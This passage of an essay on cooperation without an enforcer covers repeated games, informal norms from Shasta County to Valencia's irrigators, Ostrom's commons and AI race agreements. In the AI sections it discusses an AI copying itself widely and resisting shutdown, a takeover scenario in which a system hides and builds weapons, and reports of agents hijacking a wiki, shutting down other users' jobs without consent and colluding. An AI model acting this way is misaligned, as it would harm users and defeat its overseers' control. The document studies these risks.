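The same chapter shows how a known ending destroys cooperation. In the last round, neither party can be punished later, so both defect. Because they know this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A government that expects the AI race to end soon with one side victorious may think it is close to the last round. An uncertain end weakens this logic but does not guarantee good conduct. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised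 AI Race Experiment* (2026), play lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each one. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps towards a final prize, and a safe move only one. Players turned to unsafe moves when they fell behind.

Even patient parties may fail to cooperate. If each expects the other to always defect, each does best by defecting too, at any value of δ. The condition shows that cooperation can last once it has begun, but it does not explain how two hostile parties would begin to trust each other.

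### Detection and decisive advantage

Suppose that in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a party gets 5 for cheating a cooperator (T), 3 if both cooperate (R) and 1 if both defect (P), and that each party values the next round at 0.9 times the current one (δ). Cooperating for ever is then worth 3/0.1 = 30, and mutual defection for ever is worth 1/0.1 = 10. A party that cheats and is certain to face permanent retaliation gets 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, which is less than the 30 it would get by cooperating.

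Cheats often hope that nobody will notice. Suppose the other side detects a single breach with probability d, and that cooperation continues as before if it does not. From the next round on, the cheat can expect 10d + 30(1−d), which simplifies to 30−20d. Cheating once is then worth

5 + 0.9(30−20d) = 32−18d.

Cooperation holds when 30 ≥ 32 − 18d, so d must be at least 1/9, or about 0.11. A cheat gains 2 at once but risks losing 18, so inspectors would need to catch only one breach in nine.

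But suppose a breach also has a probability q of giving the cheat a decisive advantage, and so putting it beyond punishment. The cheat then takes 5 in every later round, worth 50 in all from the next round. If the breach does not bring that advantage, detection works as before. The value of cheating becomes

5 + 0.9[50q + (1−q)(30−20d)] = 32 + 18q − 18d(1−q).

For cooperation to hold, this must not exceed 30, so

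18d(1−q) ≥ 2 + 18q.

If detection is certain (d=1), this reduces to 16 ≥ 36q, so q can be at most about 0.44. If inspectors catch half of all breaches (d=0.5), it reduces to 7 ≥ 27q, and the limit falls to about 0.26. At d=0.25 it is only 0.11. Better inspection raises the limit, but the agreement fails whenever the chance of decisive advantage is above 0.44, because even perfect inspectors would too often report the breach to a government that could no longer respond.

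The limit on q depends heavily on the payoffs. The example assumes that a victor gains no more per round than an ordinary cheat. If victory were worth 20 a round instead of 5, the limit with perfect detection would drop from 0.44 to about 0.09. But a developer that might lose control of its winning AI system should value victory less, which makes cheating less attractive.

The model also leaves out false alarms. If each round carried a 5 per cent chance that a mistaken accusation would end cooperation for good, an honest party's expected value would fall from 30 to about 24. The threat of permanent retaliation is also doubtful, because both sides would gain by forgiving a breach and starting again, and a cheat may count on that. Punishing also hurts the punisher, so with more than two parties, each may leave it to the others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists similar gaps in its own model,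 in which two players choose once between racing and stopping. That model leaves out intermediate options, such as spending more on safety while continuing to build, and the possibility that the loser carries on after someone else has won.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may start a war to stop a rival that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The rival may not intend to use its advantage against the other state's sovereignty, but it has to show this convincingly. A promise alone would not be enough, since a state that did intend to exploit its lead would make the same promise.

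### Agreements that weaken with time

A breach can also become more likely to succeed while both sides are complying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop training more capable systems, but their stocks of computer chips keep growing, so a country that secretly restarted would advance faster the later it did so. The follower would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it restarted after two years.

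Monitoring costs money in Gan's model, and each country will pay no more for it than it gains from cooperating. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring a breach takes more monitoring. In the main example, the agreement stops being self-enforcing after 18.9 months. It lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never works if monitoring costs twice as much. If both sides do verified safety research during the pause, it lasts 25.5 months. The proposal Gan is testing calls for a five-year pause, longer than any of these. The figures depend on assumed payoffs, but the model still gives a reason to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

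Fear of disaster, like fear of retaliation, can hold an agreement together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can race, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The main results cover patterns of behavior in which firms respond to the current state of the race. Among these, only racing is stable if the risk is low enough, and only restraint is stable if it is high. In between, either can persist, so the firms' expectations of each other matter.

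The leader has a reason to stop because disaster would ruin it too. But firms will act on their own estimates of the risk, and optimistic firms may race when the true danger would justify stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint was also harder to sustain when firms could hide new capabilities until release, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival responded. Rules that make firms disclose what they have built internally would therefore help even if no authority had the power to order a slowdown.

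### The security dilemma

The condition for cooperation does not include S, the payoff to a party that keeps its word while the other cheats, because it assumes each party already trusts the other to cooperate. A government deciding whether to begin an agreement does not know whether its rival will cooperate. In the example with δ=0.9, if the government thinks the rival will practise permanent retaliation with probability p and otherwise defect from the start, cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when 16p ≥ (1−p)(1−S). If S is 0, a 6 per cent chance that the rival is trustworthy is enough. If being cheated would be ruinous, say S=−100, the government needs to be about 86 per cent sure.

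Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, regards this fear of exploitation as the main force behind the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and any navy able to do that could also threaten German trade and colonies. The British foreign secretary Edward Grey argued that naval superiority would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He was right about the danger to Britain, but the British often overlooked the danger their own navy posed to Germany's trade and colonies.

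Jervis argues that the security dilemma is more severe when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look alike. A state can wait for clear evidence of hostility if defence is easy, but if attack is easy it may have lost by the time the evidence arrives. Leaders' beliefs about which is easier can matter as much as the facts. Before 1914 most leaders thought the next war would be short and that whoever moved first would win, so they rushed to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

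When weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence, peaceful states can recognise one another and get warning if one of them turns aggressive. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look alike. AI may come close to this situation in some fields. The same chips can train a model to design medicines or to break into computer networks, and a hostile government can describe either project as research. But AI that finds flaws in software could also help defenders repair them, so attack need not have the advantage everywhere.

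Jervis suggests inspections and splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct before it risks much. For AI, rivals might first declare their computing facilities, then admit inspectors, and only then limit training. Small steps reduce what a cheater can gain at each stage, including the chance of a decisive advantage. But Jervis acknowledges that even perfect inspection cannot reveal what a government will want in ten years.

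Reassurance can also be dangerous. Many in Britain blamed the First World War on mutual fear, which made them too ready to believe that Hitler had limited grievances that concessions could satisfy. And anarchy does some harm even when states read each other correctly. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) argues that arming to deter an attack makes peace more expensive, and therefore less valuable, for the state that arms. That state then has more reason to attack, so its rivals need more arms too.

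### Whether attackers have a dilemma of their own

In May 2026 a post on an online forum about AI risk challenged the common belief that attackers usually have the advantage. Pessimists argue that a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once, but the post replied that this assumes an attack is a single event. A large attack has many stages, and the attacker has to stay hidden through all of them, while the defender may need to notice only one. Larger operations are more likely to attract attention, and anyone who takes part can expose the plan. If detection is likely and the punishment would outweigh the gains, a calculating attacker will hold back. The post concluded that many centres of power could coexist without an autocratic enforcer as long as they maintained these conditions.

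A secret project is more likely to be exposed when more people take part. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that somebody does so that year is about 87 per cent with 200 people and about 18 per cent with 20. AI systems can do work that once needed a large staff, so a secret AI project may have far fewer people who could expose it. A detection rate based on past weapons programmes may therefore be too optimistic.

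The main reply is that superintelligence would make attacks impossible to punish. Seth Herd, a former cognitive scientist who now writes about AI alignment, argues this in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. He imagines a world in which many people control AI systems that obey orders and can improve themselves. Sooner or later, someone tells such a system to hide, build factories underground or even in space, improve itself, and develop weapons that nobody has planned for. Whoever does this first probably wins. Herd compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma played only once by a growing number of players. In the terms of the worked example, q is close to 1 and d is low.

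One commenter objected that Herd's premises conflict. Herd argues that stopping other AI systems from appearing would be too difficult for anyone to manage, but if the first attacker can defeat everyone, the first developer could also stop the others. Herd answered that stopping them might be possible but very hard, and that the danger is that someone attempts it late, violently, or for bad reasons. Another commenter doubted that attack has such a large advantage outside biotechnology. Herd thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI might survive for a time, though not indefinitely.

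The two positions apply to different stages, so they conflict less than they seem to. Before anyone has superintelligence, building it takes chips, electricity and people, and rivals may be able to detect the attempt and respond. Once someone has it, if Herd is right, detection may come too late. So an agreement without an enforcer has its best chance if it prohibits the steps that lead to a decisive advantage. An agreement that let every party build superintelligence and banned only attacking with it would depend on punishment when punishment might no longer be possible.

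### Which dangers retaliation can restrain

Retaliation is most useful against racing and conflict between states or firms, because they deal with one another repeatedly. Governments can also threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, an idea borrowed from nuclear deterrence. Cooperation still depends on detecting breaches early and on nobody gaining a lead that the others can't counter.

The threat of retaliation does much less to prevent misuse. A lone attacker may deal with the victims only once, and may expect to die in the attack or escape identification. Someone who prefers general ruin to peace ranks P above R, which raises the threshold for δ above 1. Since δ can never be that high, the threat cannot deter such a person. Threats may still influence the companies whose AI systems that person would use, since those companies have customers and assets to protect.

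Loss of control is harder to assess, because the possible cheat is an AI system. Retaliation could restrain it only if it had aims beyond the moment of cheating that people could still frustrate afterwards. A system that cared only about its current task would be indifferent to later punishment. One that expected its developer to replace it next month would be in its last round, and one that had already copied itself widely might have little to fear from a shutdown. Developers could try to give an AI system something to lose, for example by promising to keep it running if it behaved well. The system would have to believe the promise, and if it valued its continued operation, it would also have a motive to resist anyone able to end it.

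## Informal norms in close-knit groups

In the repeated games of the last section, a cheat had to fear only the party he had cheated. In a small community, everyone who hears about the cheating can refuse to deal with him. Scholars of law, economics and anthropology have studied several groups that kept order largely this way.

### Stray cattle in Shasta County

In 1982 the law professor Robert Ellickson interviewed residents of Shasta County, in northern California, to test an idea of the economist Ronald Coase. Coase had imagined a rancher whose cattle eat a neighbouring farmer's crops, and argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would end up with the same herds and fences whether or not the law made the rancher pay. Shasta County suited the test because its elected board could change the law for a particular area. On "open range" a rancher generally owed nothing when his cattle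 strayed onto unfenced land, and on "closed range" he owed for all the damage they did when they strayed.

Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, found that whether land was legally open or closed range made no difference to how neighbours settled disputes. Coase's explanation would be that they bargained over their legal rights, but the residents ignored those rights. Of 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived on, but few knew the details of the law. Local lawyers and insurance adjusters knew even less about where the boundaries ran.

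Nearly everyone believed that an owner should be responsible for his animals wherever they strayed, and that a good neighbour puts up with small losses. A farmer who found a stray cow would telephone its owner, who was expected to fetch it quickly and apologise. Sometimes the animal stayed for months, eating feed worth $10 to $100, and the farmer almost never asked for payment. Neighbours kept a rough mental account of who owed whom, including for water, fence repairs and work for the volunteer fire department. One man lost several hundred dollars' worth of hay to a neighbour's herd and declined compensation, partly because he preferred that the neighbour owe him.

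A few people let their debts pile up. Ellickson lists four responses to them, from mildest to most serious:

1. The victim retaliates personally, beginning with gossip.
2. The victim complains to county officials.
3. The victim asks for money without using a lawyer.
4. The victim sues.

Gossip was usually enough. If it failed, a victim might drive the animals somewhere inconvenient, or threaten to shoot them. Killing trespassing livestock is a crime in California, yet six landowners freely said they had made such threats, and Ellickson learned of two people who had carried them out. He counts fear of violence among the main reasons for order in the county. In most years nobody there filed a lawsuit over stray livestock.

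These methods worked badly on one large rancher, whom he calls Frank Ellis. Neighbours gossiped about Ellis's roaming herds, then reported him to the Cattlemen's Association, whose good opinion they expected him to want. Ellis cared about neither the gossip nor the association's opinion, so his neighbours turned to the government. They petitioned to close the range, and a county supervisor told Ellis he would support the petition unless Ellis built three miles of fence. The petition failed. One neighbour sued, and Ellis's insurer paid $400 to settle.

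Yngvesson, in *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's 1991 book *Order without Law*, doubts that the county's order was ever beyond the law's reach. Ranching families had been there for generations and knew the officials, while newcomers on small plots had few allies. On this reading, neighbourliness partly reflected the ranchers' standing, and petitions and lawsuits were a normal part of the struggle over whose way of life would survive. The criticism is persuasive about who held power, but most neighbours still settled their quarrels without knowing what the law said, so the law cannot have determined the terms of those settlements.

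### The hypothesis and its limits

Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, calls a group close-knit when its members' continuing relationships give each of them enough power and information to exercise informal control over the others. He hypothesizes that such groups tend to develop norms that maximize their members' total welfare, at least "for the ordinary run of problems".

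Ellickson tests his theory of norms on whalers, who often disputed who owned a whale that one ship had struck and another had caught. In the Greenland fishery, a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line attached it to that boat. This suited the slow, docile right whale. Sperm whales dived and fought, so lines often broke, and American whalers who hunted them tended to award the whale to the first crew to harpoon it, provided that crew kept up the chase. Both rules rewarded the hardest part of the work and left little to argue about. For more than a century, American whalers did not take such disputes to American courts.

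Ellickson admits that explanations made after the fact can be too neat. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of the 1991 book, objects that Ellickson does not explain where good norms come from, and suggests that they evolve. If so, a community facing a new danger may not have time to develop them.

The whalers' norms settled who owned each whale but did not limit the catch, and whalers emptied one fishery after another. Ellickson thinks a quota would have required scientific knowledge and worldwide monitoring that informal norms could not supply. He adds that New Englanders may have gained by taking the whales before competitors from elsewhere arrived, even if the world lost overall. Posner's *Law, economics, and inefficient norms* (1996) therefore describes a version of the hypothesis limited to well-informed, similarly endowed people whose cooperation does not harm outsiders.

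The whalers' restraint also weakened as their industry declined. All five reported American lawsuits over whales at sea came from one fishery, and nearly all concerned catches made between 1852 and 1862. Ellickson suggests that some captains saw they had few voyages left and decided to cheat, as the theory of repeated games predicts for players near the last round.

### Merchants and their reputations

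Diamond dealers often buy on credit, and a diamond is easy to hide and hard to value. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members agreed to take disputes among themselves to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts. The club posted each applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object. The arbitrators kept an award secret if the loser paid promptly. If a member did not pay within ten working days, the club posted the member's photograph again and notified the other exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. In one case the arbitrators ordered a dealer who had wrongly accused another of theft to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

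Credit Slips' *Commerce Without Law* (2017), discussing a later book by Barak Richman, says the diamond market has operated largely independently of the state for decades. But dealers were still subject to other powers. New York courts would confirm the club's awards, and rabbinical courts could ban an Orthodox dealer from Jewish community life. At the time of Bernstein's study, the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough diamonds and gave better stones to dealers who followed its rules.

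The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean who relied on agents in distant ports. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, argues that an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing the business of the whole group. When word spread that Abun ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem had embezzled a trader's money, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reply that none of Greif's examples proves that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce their agreements with agents.

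Greif replies that he always said the traders used courts for some purposes, such as registering agreements and making misconduct public. He also says that his critics misread Abun's case, because the "court" in which people discussed the accusation was a *majlis*, a word for any place where people gather. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much the traders relied on reputation and how much on courts. According to a historian Greif quotes, Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network, which shows that gossip can punish quickly but does not reliably undo a mistake.

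### Feud among the Nuer

The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, lived further from any state than these merchants did. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied them in the 1930s as British colonial rule was tightening, called their condition "ordered anarchy" in *The Nuer* (1940). If a man killed another, the dead man's kin had a duty to avenge him. The killer could take refuge with a "leopard-skin chief", who could not command anyone but went between the families and urged the victim's kin to accept cattle as compensation. Honour required them to refuse at first, but they usually gave way.

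People who lived near one another had good reasons to settle disputes, since they shared pastures and married into one another's families. These reasons weakened with distance, and members of different tribes did not expect compensation at all. The threat of a feud discouraged killing, but when it failed, revenge could fall on relatives who had done nothing. A society armed with spears can survive occasional failures of this kind.

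### The conditions applied to AI developers

Informal order in these cases depended on four conditions. Members had to expect to keep dealing with one another, and they had to learn quickly who had misbehaved. Power had to be spread widely enough that no member could safely defy all the others. Finally, the group had to be able to shut out a persistent offender, which the diamond club could do but Ellis's neighbours could not. Elinor Ostrom found similar conditions in her studies of shared fisheries and pastures.

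Frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable AI models, partly meet the first condition. There are few of them, and their researchers move between them, taking habits and friendships along. Something similar happened in whaling, where 149 men from the island of Nantucket had commanded British ships by 1812. But a firm that expects to win the AI race outright within a few years has less reason to care what its rivals will think of it afterwards.

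AI companies have less information about one another than ranchers do. A rancher can see someone else's cow in his field, but AI companies hide their training runs and sometimes their accidents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites news reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in the spring of 2026, an incident that became public only in September.

Power is still fairly evenly spread among the leading firms, though that would end if one gained a decisive advantage. Exclusion is the hardest condition to meet. Developers can refuse to share research with a reckless rival, but they cannot stop it from training models. Chip makers and cloud companies could do so by refusing to supply it, but they would lose sales. If they acted together, they would have the kind of power over AI that De Beers had over diamonds, and the industry would no longer be a clear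 case of order without a ruler.

Even a close-knit group of developers might adopt the wrong norms. The hypothesis predicts norms that serve members, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders. For example, a norm of keeping quiet about one another's accidents could benefit developers while making everyone else less safe.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists offer the best scientific precedent for restraint that also protects outsiders. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, including some that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. They had no power to enforce the request, but scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed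 to end the pause for most experiments and to match precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines for the research it funded.

The biologists had several advantages in keeping to the pause that AI developers lack. Academic biologists make their reputations by publishing, so anyone who ran a forbidden experiment would have had to keep it secret or admit to it. An AI company can sell access to a model without publishing how it made the model. Waiting delayed the biologists' work by months but didn't put billions of dollars at stake, and most of them depended on public funders who could later turn the norm into a rule.

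The norm also did less to restrain people who worked in secret. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and in the same decade the Soviet Union built a covert biological weapons programme that drew on the new genetics. The organisers had left weapons off the agenda.

### Companies' promises and pressure from staff

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House they would test their models before release and share information about risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish the limits beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. As a result, many leading developers published safety policies, which outsiders can compare with the companies' conduct. Some later laws made such policies compulsory.

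Competition has weakened these promises. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The September 2026 White House commitment, described earlier, leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Ranchers retaliate by driving away a stray herd, which hurts its owner. OpenAI's clause is also a form of retaliation, but a company that responds to a careless rival by becoming less careful puts the public at greater risk.

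Staff can put pressure on a company because their skills are scarce. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. Employees showed more power at OpenAI in November 2023, but they used it against the board, the body responsible for restraining the company. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

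Resignations have mainly brought information into the open. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. That month, after an outcry, OpenAI began releasing former staff from agreements not to criticise it. None of these protests stopped a company from training a model. A worried employee who resigns also loses access to the evidence and leaves the decisions to less worried colleagues.

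### Groups of AI agents

Companies increasingly give work to groups of AI agents, so it matters whether the agents can keep one another in order. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of agents shared a renewable resource such as a fishery, and most groups failed to preserve it, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents propose and vote on rules, which the software then carried out. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the whole-group survival rate by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to keep all five agents alive, the advantage disappeared.

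Paliskara and colleagues tested agents that served different people in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and each had an agent that could message the other agents. These teams achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 12 per cent with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent with Opus 5 and 32 per cent with Sonnet 5. Larger teams were more passive, with the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything falling from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

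A leader often helped, but rules sometimes worked without one. In a simulated clinic, patients' agents competed for appointments in a full calendar. After the researchers gave every agent the same instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what it heard, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The single coordinating agent, without those instructions, reached 84.3 per cent.

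*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents that shared a goal. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model as the single agent. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Over about 30 runs of each arrangement, the share of sepsis cases caught with Anthropic's Mythos Preview was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 5 with the older Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without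 spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it, and those differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The link was weaker on the news task. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead who could change any file.

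That remedy seems to support Hobbes slightly, while the clinic result points the other way. Neither experiment is a good test of Ellickson's hypothesis, because the agents met for only one task, had no lasting reputation to protect and followed rules that people had written for them. Norms might develop among agents that dealt with one another for months.

Agents built on the same model also lack the variety of a human community. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning kept avoiding a road with room on it. Of the 240 people in the study, 129 averaged journeys under 60 minutes, and no agent did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between services. With two of the models tested, groups used the services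 much better when each agent received a different random number than when all received the same one. A group of near-identical agents may therefore be poor at catching errors that all its members share.

Better cooperation among agents would not necessarily make people safer. *Draining the Energy Commons* also cites market experiments in which agents colluded or divided up a market without being told to. Agents that learned to keep order among themselves could likewise learn to cover for one another, which would make them poor guards against loss of control.

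## Ostrom's commons and polycentric governance

The American whalers emptied one fishing ground after another despite their norms. A fishing ground, like a forest, pasture or irrigation canal, is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep users out and each use leaves less for others. For much of the twentieth century, many economists expected people who shared such a resource to ruin it unless an outsider stopped them. Their reasoning resembles Hobbes's, with overgrazing in place of violence.

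### Hardin's tragedy and its two remedies

The biologist Garrett Hardin made this expectation famous in "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 essay in *Science*. He imagined a pasture open to every herdsman. Whoever adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage from the extra grazing. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and one more animal earns its owner 1 but does 2 worth of damage. The owner gains 1 and bears only 0.2 of the damage, so he adds the animal, although the group loses 1. All ten reason the same way and keep adding animals until the grass is gone.

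This argument seemed to leave two remedies, dividing the resource among private owners or putting it under state control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how readily writers on the environment chose state control. Hardin himself wrote in 1978 that people in a crowded world must answer to a coercive force outside themselves, which he called a "Leviathan," after Hobbes.

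Ostrom thought both camps claimed too much. If two herdsmen split a pasture and rain falls on only one half, one of them may be ruined in a year when sharing would have saved both. Nobody can fence in fish or running water. State control has a different weakness, which she illustrated with a game between two herdsmen. Each earns 10 if both hold back and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. A state that fines every overgrazer 2 and never makes a mistake gives both a reason to hold back.

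But suppose the state judges each herdsman correctly only with probability r, and otherwise fines him for holding back or fails to fine him for overgrazing. If the other herdsman holds back, holding back earns 10 − 2(1−r) and overgrazing earns 11 − 2r, so holding back is better only when r is above 0.75. At r = 0.7 both overgraze, and each loses 1.4 on average to fines, which leaves them worse off than with no state. A single authority over AI would also need to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones reliably, because its fines or prohibitions would do harm when it guessed wrong.

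Ostrom added a third possibility, in which the herdsmen write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. The contract is worthwhile as long as each herdsman's share of the cost is below the 10 he gains. Professional sports leagues similarly hire their own officials to stop members from cheating. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons.

### The irrigators of Valencia

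Farms on the plain around Valencia, in eastern Spain, are mostly smaller than a hectare and get too little rain, so farmers depend on the Turia River, whose flow has swung between drought and flood. Eighty-four irrigators from two of its canals met in May 1435 to approve written rules on who could take water, who would maintain the canals and what the fines would be for breaking the rules. Some of the rules were already centuries old, and farmers there have continued to meet and revise them since.

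The right to water belongs to the land, in proportion to its area. When water is moderately scarce, which is most of the time, the farmers along each channel take turns in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer may take as much as he needs but may not waste any, and if he is not ready he must wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need come first, and officials decide how long each farmer may keep his gate open.

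The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal himself. He employs guards called ditch-riders. On Thursday mornings, the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the cathedral door. They question the parties in front of onlookers, without lawyers, and decide at once. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

Medieval farmers were tempted to steal water and ready to fight over it, but the farmer next in line had every reason to stand by his gate and watch the one ahead of him. Books of fines survive from Castellón, which had a very similar system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, and the usual fine was a few pennies. Farmers themselves brought about a third of the accusations. Ostrom estimated that some 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all, against roughly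 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. Even if the guards missed three of every four thefts, farmers passed up about 97 per cent of their chances to steal.

### Eight design principles

Ostrom and her colleagues first looked for particular rules that made commons last, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She then looked for more general features that the lasting commons had in common, and arrived at eight:

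1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. **Rules that fit local conditions.** Limits on use suit the place, and those who take more generally contribute more labour or money.
3. **Collective choice.** Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
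5. **Graduated sanctions.** A first or minor offence brings a light penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring heavier ones.
6. **Conflict resolution.** Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. **Recognition of the right to organise.** Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested enterprises.** Where a commons is part of a larger system, users organise their work in several layers, from the single canal to the whole river.

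Monitoring and light penalties support each other. Ostrom borrowed from the political scientist Margaret Levi the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to obey but know that cheats face punishment. Most people will keep a rule if others do, so an irrigator who watches the neighbours learns whether it is safe to keep complying. Penalties deter dishonest users and reassure honest ones, and a fine of a few pennies gives an occasional thief little cause for resentment.

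Good rules can also make monitoring take almost no extra effort. In Alanya, Turkey, about 100 fishers once fought over the best spots. From the early 1970s, members of their cooperative spent more than a decade working out a system in which fishers draw lots for named sites each September and then move one site along every day. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn meets the fisher entitled to it that morning, and the fishers settle their few disputes in the local coffeehouse.

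Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and did not claim that every principle was necessary. She also described failures, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies of the principles and found that about two-thirds supported them.

State control often did worse than the users' own rules. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) describes governments in Nepal, India, Thailand and parts of Africa that nationalised forests and then lacked the staff to guard them. The villagers' old limits had lost their legal force, so in practice anyone could cut wood. Ostrom's *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (2002) recounts Wai Fung Lam's comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. Lam found that the systems governed by farmers were in better repair, delivered more water and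 grew more food than those run by the government, even though many had dams of mud, trees and stones while the government systems often had modern engineering.

### Covenants with and without a sword

Field cases cannot show which feature made a commons succeed, so Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's claim about covenants in a laboratory. *Covenants with and without a Sword* compared covenants alone, swords alone, and the two together. A covenant was an unenforced agreement that players made by talking face to face, and a sword was the power to pay a fee to fine another player.

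Eight people played repeatedly, each with 10 or 25 tokens a round. A token earned a fixed return in one account. The other account worked like a fishery, with returns that were high at first and fell as the group put more in. The group earned most when it put 36 tokens into the shared account. If each player did the best they could for themselves, they would put in 8 tokens each, or 64 in all, and the group would earn 39 per cent of that maximum.

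The researchers gave some groups one chance to talk and others a chance before every round. Choices stayed private, so players could scold the group for a broken promise but did not know who had broken it. In the sanctioning games, a screen showed what each numbered player had done without revealing who it was. Ostrom gives these average net yields for groups with 25 tokens each:

| Conditions | Share of best possible yield | Share left after fees and fines |
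|---|---|---|
| No talking, no sanctions | 21% | no fees or fines |
| Talking once | 55% | no fees or fines |
| Talking before every round | 73% | no fees or fines |
| Sanctions without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talking once, with sanctions the researchers imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talking, then voting for their own sanctions | 93% | 90% |

Talking alone more than doubled the yield, although Hobbes and most game theorists would have dismissed it as mere words. Sanctions alone left players worse off than no sanctions, because players punished too often, sometimes apparently out of revenge. Groups that voted to adopt their own sanctions did best. They broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for groups that talked once without sanctions. But the groups that voted for sanctions may have been more cooperative to begin with.

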